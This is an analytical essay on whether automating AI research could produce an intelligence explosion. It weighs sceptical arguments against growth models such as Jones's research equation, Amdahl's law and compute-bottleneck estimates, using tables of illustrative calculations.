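François Chollet, then a Google engineer and later a co-founder of the ARC Prize, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind cannot increase its own intelligence in isolation, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely solve humanity's great problems, and that most of what anyone can do comes from tools and knowledge that other people created. He concluded that civilisation improves itself and that a better brain makes only a small difference.

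Experiments with language models give Chollet some support. Zhang and colleagues review methods for getting models to improve their own output and find that most soon stop working. In Self-Refine, one of these methods, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the answers stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Models trained on text from earlier models can also lose variety from one generation to the next, a problem called model collapse.

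But an AI company's systems can correct their mistakes by experiment. They can change a training program, run it and see whether the new model does better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. A million AI systems that shared their results would also resemble a civilisation more than a single brain. Chollet's objection is therefore weak against rapid progress in AI software, but much stronger against the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything without interacting with the world outside its data centre. Ord similarly argues that unlimited compute might not help with tasks where no program can judge the quality of the work.

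In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have offered little evidence for it. He also argued that the same research effort yields less progress over time because good ideas become harder to find, that some step in the process may be impossible to speed up, and that physical resources run out. Finally, he noted that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. At tasks such as chess, exponential growth in hardware has produced roughly linear progress.

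The last point depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year increases its odds by a third every year. Its progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds. For an AI that improves AI, the most relevant scale is how much useful research the system does, because that research speeds up the next improvement, and neither chess scale measures it.

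Thorstad is right that physical limits will end any explosion. People who expect one generally agree, but they disagree with him about how far away the limits are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that better software could still raise efficiency by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion after AI takes over the research. That range is a guess, but even the low end would be a huge improvement.

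His point about ideas is more important, but it doesn't settle the matter. A machine that improves itself has more or better researchers for each new problem, but progress speeds up only if the research force grows faster than the problems get harder.

Robin Hanson raised a different objection in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that this kind of feedback is ordinary because the whole economy already uses its tools to make better tools. Thousands of firms contribute to this process and buy from one another, so no single firm pulls far ahead. Suppose an AI project produces 1% of the innovations it uses and gets the rest from outside. If it doubles its own output of innovations, the total rises by only 1%, so the feedback has little effect.

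Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had such loops, as when engineers use computers to design computer chips. They think AI may differ because it could supply nearly all the labour that goes into the next generation of AI. A company can also put an improved system to work on its research almost at once. Hanson's objection is still a good reason to doubt that one project would leave all the others far behind, but a weaker reason to doubt rapid growth. Hanson himself has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in weeks or months.

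### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, quantified the feedback in 1985. As Ord describes his model, computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. The model assumes that AI systems take over the research that produces these doublings and run on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes half as long.

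| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | just under 4 years | 1,024 times |

The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in the model speed goes to infinity at the end of the fourth year. A graph of speed against time would have a vertical asymptote there, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite result. The model must stop describing reality before the asymptote, though it might stay accurate through a large increase in speed.

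Solomonoff's model wrongly assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about 21 times since then, so each doubling needed, on average, about 15% more research than the one before.

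That hardly changes the result. If researchers work twice as fast but have 15% more research to do each time, each doubling takes 57% as long as the previous one, and the whole series takes 4.7 years instead of 4. The outcome changes only if the research needed more than doubles each time, because each doubling then takes longer than the last, even with researchers working twice as fast.

A real chip industry has other obstacles, such as the years it takes to build a factory, so recent work has concentrated on software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a fixed stock of hardware that at first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After enough papers, efficiency doubles, and the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. The table shows two versions of their example, extended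 by one doubling.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Time | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress slows. In the second, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and the model reaches its asymptote after eight months.

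### The research equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the level of a technology and L is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is how fast the technology improves, and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The other two symbols each stand for a different kind of friction.

The value of λ (lambda) depends on how often researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers.

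β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain has halved by the time the technology is four times as good.

With human researchers, this equation does not predict an explosion. Whenever β is above 0, the percentage rate of progress falls if the number of researchers is constant. It stays steady only if that number keeps growing, as it did through the twentieth century.

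AI changes L. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C the stock of compute. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is proportional to compute times efficiency, because hardware that ran 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 once they need half as much calculation each. Putting L = C × A into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β). With compute fixed, as A rises, this rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Since λ and β are positive, λ is greater than β exactly when λ/β is greater than 1, which is also when the exponent 1 + λ − β is greater than 1.

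The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When people do the research and efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. If r is 2, doubling the effort eventually makes the software four times as efficient.

Here r always means the ratio λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is, but the two values usually differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.25.

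Like the reproduction factor k in a chain reaction, r separates growth from decay. But r can be above 1 for decades without any acceleration. Computer chips had an r of about 5, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues, but chip progress didn't explode, because a faster chip doesn't create another engineer. An explosion needs both a high enough r and machines that do the research. Machines weren't doing the research during the AI winters, so those winters are not evidence against the theory.

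### A worked case

Suppose AI has just taken over all the research on its own software, while hardware stays fixed. Efficiency starts at 1 and is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. If the exponent is exactly 1, efficiency keeps tripling every year. The table compares this case with exponents of 0.8 and 1.2.

| Years | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
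| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 4.5 | 31 | 140 | over 5 billion |

If the exponent p is above 1 and the starting growth rate is g, the asymptote comes after 1/((p − 1) × g) years. Tripling in a year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. With p at 1.2, the asymptote therefore comes after 1/(0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.5 years. With p at 0.8, efficiency still grows, but it multiplies by 2.7 in the first year and by only 1.9 in the fourth.

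After one year the three cases are close enough that a rough measurement might not distinguish them. After three years, the highest is 17 times the lowest. Near the threshold, small errors in estimating λ and β can therefore produce large errors in the forecast. Progress that is slowing can also be fast for a while. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

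The asymptote depends on the form of Jones's equation. Ord shows that if growth is proportional to A × log A instead, efficiency grows faster than any exponential but never reaches an asymptote. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this growth more plausible than Solomonoff's. Ord also shows that an asymptote requires the cycles of improvement to become arbitrarily short, which he thinks very unlikely.

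So a rising growth rate would be weak evidence that an asymptote is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would accelerate forever without becoming infinite on any date. The difference may matter little to people trying to keep up. But the 4.5 years in this example comes from the equation and isn't a forecast.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe an economy of AI researchers, but human research gives an estimate of r. The estimate is the number of times a technology improved twofold divided by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. Chips improved twofold 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so their r is about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the estimate from Bloom and colleagues implies an r of about 0.3. They measured effort by spending, and Chan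 and colleagues note that r is lower if only labour increases and equipment stays fixed.

With a range from 0.3 to 5, AI software could fall on either side of the threshold, so it has to be estimated separately. Forethought collected estimates for AI software, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
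| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much cruder. It divides the typical algorithm's improvement of 28% a year by the 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, neither of which measures how many people improve algorithms.

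Eth and Davidson then raised the figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, because training efficiency leaves out new abilities and improvements made after training, such as better tools around a model. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the amount of hardware stops growing, since researchers would have no new compute for experiments. Both adjustments are judgments, and the final range includes the threshold.

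In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give newer estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field and compared it with the average growth in software efficiency. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so an r below 1 is quite possible in both.

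Ho and Whitfill don't trust these numbers much, for two reasons. First, ideas move between fields, so a count of language papers leaves out relevant work done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around a layer of the network and owe a lot to work on images. Second, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, with no year-by-year record, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

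They also estimated r using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. With compute given two thirds of the weight, research inputs grew at about 1.15, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in inputs gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold. But this method credits OpenAI's researchers with ideas that came from universities and other companies. If outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as seems likely, the true r is higher.

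Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. The historical data come from years when compute grew rapidly, and the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so some of the gain that researchers attribute to better software may have come from more hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high for a period when hardware is fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, which could make r look too low. These improvements have become more important since 2024.

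The estimates are also less independent than their number suggests. Most of the AI figures come from researchers at Epoch AI using similar methods, and Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the 22-author paper by Chan and colleagues. I think the estimates make an r above 1 somewhat more likely than not for human-era software research, but they don't show whether r will stay above 1.

### From r to a speed

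Chan and colleagues think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, which they expect would create a very large workforce. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that an expert-level system needs no more computation per task than today's systems, but the first ones may need far more.

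To find out how fast the loop could run, they averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields and got 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The calculation has four steps:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies it by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. Multiplying the growth rate by ten takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
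4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for software used in training. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

After roughly a year and a half, AI software would improve ten times as fast as it does now and would be several hundred times more efficient. That efficiency gain is far below even the lowest limit that Forethought assumes, so the calculation doesn't depend on efficiency growing forever.

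The estimate of 1.40 for λ is a problem because λ can't be above 1 in Jones's equation if researchers duplicate one another's work. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much progress. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 in earlier studies unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right even if λ and β aren't. The speed of the explosion also depends on the difference between λ and β, so a correct r can still give the wrong date.

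The next table repeats the calculation for several values of r, with more realistic values of λ. The first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

| r | Time to a tenfold faster pace, with no duplication (λ = 1) | The same, with heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | never | never |
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 6 years |
| 1.4 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.9 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
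| 3.2 | 11 months | 1.6 years |

The first and last values above 1 are close to the ends of Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models. Within that interval, the acceleration could take less than a year or more than a decade. The estimate of a year and a half is a reasonable illustration of what the equation implies, but the data don't establish it.

The 17-month estimate may also be too long. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace that human researchers achieve today with some help from AI, and it includes no immediate gain from adding millions of AI researchers. Forethought expects such a gain to cut the initial doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the total would fall from 17 months to less than four.

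### Why the figures need full automation

These calculations measure time from when AI can do every part of AI research, so they don't predict a fast explosion within a year and a half of today. The new equation replaces all the human labour in Jones's equation with compute times efficiency. If people still have to do some of the work, doubling efficiency doesn't double the labour available for that part, so the exponent overstates the feedback.

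The equation also treats labour as the only input, with no separate terms for experimental compute, training data or the months a training run takes. Ho and Whitfill estimate that a simple allowance for experimental compute would reduce each of their values of r to about a third of its original value, putting them all below 1.

Even without these limits, the equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers more directly than growth in their intelligence, which is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would probably change very little. Anyone applying the equation to more intelligent systems has to assume that a given improvement in training is worth a proportionate increase in the number of researchers. The feedback is stronger than the equation implies if one brilliant researcher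 is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, and weaker if intelligence grows much more slowly than efficiency.

Experiments could narrow some of this uncertainty before full automation. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measuring how many useful improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. A company that had automated nearly all the work in one area of software could time the doublings directly. If each took longer than the last while hardware stayed fixed, r would be below 1 and the feedback loop would be weakening in that area.

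## Bottlenecks and the automation of the last tasks

The growth equation for self-improving AI applies once machines do every part of AI research. Until then, people still do some of the work, and no project can finish until their part is done. Many economists expect AI to change the world slowly because of bottlenecks like this. But bottlenecks can make a change abrupt as well as delay it, because a process that waits for its slowest step gains most of its speed when a machine takes over that step.

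### What the last tasks are worth

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines take over a share f of the work and do it instantly. People still need 100 × (1 − f) days for the rest, so the project goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run in sequence. Real machines also take time. If they work 30 times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/30).

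| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if machines take no time | Speed-up if machines are 30 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.9 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 7.7 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 12 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 23 times |
| 100% | no limit | 30 times |

If a laboratory automates another ten percentage points of its research every year, and the automated work takes no time, it will be only twice as fast after five years. A sceptic could then reasonably say that automating half the work had hardly mattered. The speed-up is fivefold after eight years and tenfold after nine, and it reaches a hundredfold less than eleven months later, although the pace of automation has not changed.

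The jump at the end is much smaller if machines aren't enormously faster than people. At 30 times human speed, automating the last 1% raises the speed-up only from 23 to 30. The jump also disappears if each remaining task is harder to automate than the one before. If researchers automate half of the remaining human work each year, the speed-up is 2 after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three, which is ordinary exponential growth. This pattern is quite likely as long as each task needs its own tool, because researchers automate the easy tasks first. But an AI system that could replace a whole researcher could take over all the remaining tasks at about the same time.

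### Weak links in the economy

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a similar idea into a model of economic growth. Their economy needs many tasks, and a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, scarce tasks hold everything back. With σ at one half, output is

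Y = 1/(s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …)

where each x is the amount of a task and each s is that task's initial share of spending. If machines supply one task without limit, its term disappears and output rises to 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law again. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so by this formula infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer.

As automation makes a task cheaper, people also spend less of their income on it and more on work that machines can't do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It helps explain why American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years while machines took over most of the work in farming and weaving.

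Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. He thinks it distinctly possible that AI will eventually speed up growth, but argues in the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that machines first have to take over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts his reasoning and his assumption that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

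*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, estimates how much weak links have mattered in the United States. It finds that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarises the implication as being that growth could become explosive after a 75-year delay. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites two other figures from the paper: output about 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

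The same model can also produce much faster growth. Its fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), assumes that all machines improve at the pace of computer chips. Growth then reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in less than six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% and objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. The objection is fair because a company run by machines could drop payroll and commuting instead of automating them. The historical figures also come from machines that each did a few jobs, so while they are a good guide to how quickly such tools spread, they are a poor guide to a machine that could learn most jobs.

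### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson combined weak links with self-improving AI in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His model runs in a loop:

1. Developers buy more chips, and both chips and algorithms improve. Together these raise effective compute, meaning the amount of calculation adjusted for better algorithms.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the mental tasks in the economy.
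3. AI that does those tasks speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and it raises output, which pays for more chips.
4. Effective compute then grows faster, and AI takes over further tasks.

In Davidson's model, as in the work of Aghion and his colleagues, the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the others. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of mental tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He guessed that the second system would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. His median estimate for takeoff was about three years, with a one-in-four chance of less than a year and a one-in-five chance of more than ten.

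These results are now mainly of historical interest. In Davidson's best-guess run, full automation came in the early 2040s, but that date depended on a very uncertain estimate of the compute needed to train a human-level system. Effective compute has also grown quickly since he ran the model. If training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and increases by a factor of 10,000 in about three and a half years. Takeoff would then last about as long as his median estimate even if AI did nothing to speed it up. But nobody has measured the 10,000-fold gap, and a wider one would lengthen the takeoff.

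### Compute for experiments

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people use today, each would have a thousandth as many as each person has now. How much this matters depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. The table gives both inputs equal weight and holds compute fixed.

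| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | no limit |

If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a human research team of constant size would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

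Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by increasing its compute per employee much more than a company that needs the two in fixed proportions. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute between 2014 and 2024.

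They then estimated σ in two ways. When they counted all research compute equally, σ was 2.58, which means compute and researchers were good substitutes. The second estimate instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even though computation got cheaper. This estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

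The data can't show which count is right. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of experiments near the size of the largest models never changes, so we can't learn from the data what companies do when such experiments become more plentiful. The one-third figure is also doubtful. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

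The estimate of 2.58 isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, even though research effort would have a ceiling at 0.89 but not at 2.58. The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

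A direct test would be to check whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a researcher can learn what she needs from a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Small experiments are a good guide to some ideas, but they understate the value of others, such as the transformer. AI systems doing research might also waste fewer experiments than people do, but company records from before 2025 can't show whether they would.

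Even a tight compute bottleneck wouldn't stop progress while the world builds more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, growing about 3.3-fold a year. But if companies make their largest models bigger at the same rate, the number of experiments they can run at that size won't grow.

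### The length of a training run

An AI system that discovers a better way to train models usually has to wait until the new model is trained before it can benefit. Jones's equation leaves out this delay, so each improvement contributes to the next one immediately. Ord shows that including the delay changes the mathematics.

Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, with time measured in three-month units. If improvement is continuous, ability becomes infinite after three months. If each improvement instead requires a three-month training run, which adds the square of the current ability, then ability is 2 after the first run, 6 after the second, 42 after the third and 1,806 after a year. This growth is extremely fast, but ability can't become infinite on any date, because only a finite number of runs have finished by then and each has added a finite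 amount.

Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time. He proves that ability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up to infinity. The gains can get smaller with each cycle. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough, because their sum has no limit. But if the generation times shrink too slowly, no gains, however large, can produce an asymptote.

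The table shows how many cycles fit into three years if the first training run takes three months and nothing else takes any time.

| Length of each run | Cycles finished after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Can there be an asymptote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | 4 | 8 | 12 | No |
| 3 months divided by the number of the run | 30 | 1,673 | about 91,000 | No |
| 10% shorter each time | 4 | 15 | no limit | Yes, after 30 months |
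| 10% shorter each time, but never under a week | 4 | 15 | 60 | No |

Whether an equation has an asymptote is a poor guide to how fast it grows over the next year or two. If the first run takes three months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, the equation has an asymptote. If the nth run instead takes three months divided by n, there is no asymptote, yet more than a hundred times as many runs finish in the first two years.

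Developers can shorten training runs to some extent. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train the same model in half the time or a better one in the same time. Daniel Eth and Davidson considered systems that kept using their gains to train faster, but Ord expects generation times to reach some minimum. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but it improves only a small part of the system, and the gains probably run out quickly. A better pre-training method takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades.

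He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. AI first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As machines take over more of the work and shorten the cycles, the growth rate itself rises. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off near some limit. His model normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. Such growth could still be dangerous, since even a constant tenfold speed-up, which wouldn't change the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human research into every year.

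Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* concerns a related limit. Much research has to happen in order, because the result of one experiment determines which one is worth running next. A project that needs ten such experiments, each lasting a week, takes at least ten weeks no matter how many researchers work on it.

### Work that is hard to check

AI research might speed up without AI getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI can practise those more easily because a program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, whereas many broad abilities have no such quick check.

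Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changed. Mathematics and other programming would probably benefit for the same reason. Narrow progress could become broad if an AI system searching for efficient algorithms found one that lets models learn from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

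A measure of narrow ability can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, though its reliability has only reached 100%. He warns that METR's time horizon works in a similar way. A model with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly and still be unable to learn from experience.

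Acceleration can also come in spurts if AI helps with only part of the research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, a gain of only 9%, and a third brings less than 1%. Progress then slows until AI learns to improve the other process.

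Some processes also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms, however, have improved by several orders of magnitude. A company that measured the effect of AI during a spurt of improvement could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion, and one that measured just after it could conclude that AI had stopped helping.

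### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

AI can improve chips and other technologies as well as software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled research in all these fields together. In the model, AI workers speed up research in each field, and progress in one field helps the others. AI also raises economic output, some of which pays for more chips and therefore more AI workers. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

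In the simplest version, automating only 13% of tasks in every sector is enough to make growth explosive, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has run into diminishing returns more slowly than other research.

The paper also simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and this economy reaches a singularity within six years. The six years start when software research is fully automated, not today.

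The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. It sets σ at 1, so abundant AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks by value and the number of AI workers rises a thousandfold. With σ at 1, output becomes about 2.5 times as large and keeps growing as companies add AI workers. With σ at one half, output rises by 15%, and adding more AI workers makes almost no difference. Jones and Tonetti's model has much in common with this one, and a large part of the disagreement between their long delay and this six-year singularity comes from how well tasks can replace one another.

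Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but argue that machines can overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. If σ is one half and AI workers are unlimited, output is 1/(1 − f) times its original level, where f is the automated share. For output to double every year, AI would have to take over half of the remaining human work every year. Past automation has been far slower. Davidson and colleagues add that even an explosive economy could take many decades to reach its asymptote if it were only just above the threshold.

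Delays weaken the six-year result further. A chip factory takes years to build, and Ord's theorem rules out an asymptote unless the time each pass around the loop takes shrinks towards zero. The simulation is useful evidence that loops too weak to cause an explosion separately can cause one together, but much weaker evidence about when it would happen.

### Adoption outside the laboratory

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters less than most people in this debate assume. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, they distinguish between inventing new methods, building products on them, and adopting those products. Methods can advance quickly, but companies and professions take years to change how they work. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

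Electricity is one of their examples. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors. In medicine, mistakes slow adoption further. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it in a hospital. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems for a long time before relying on them.

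Recent evidence gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice small gains, and the survey is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet, but its results fit slow adoption much better than an economy already taking off. Politics can also slow the growth of computing capacity. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

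Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. Doctors and lawyers, for example, began consulting chatbots themselves, sometimes against the rules. A language model also needs much less new equipment than an electric motor did, since anyone with a phone can use it. But asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around it, so this reply applies better to individual use than to the kind of redesign that made electricity so productive.

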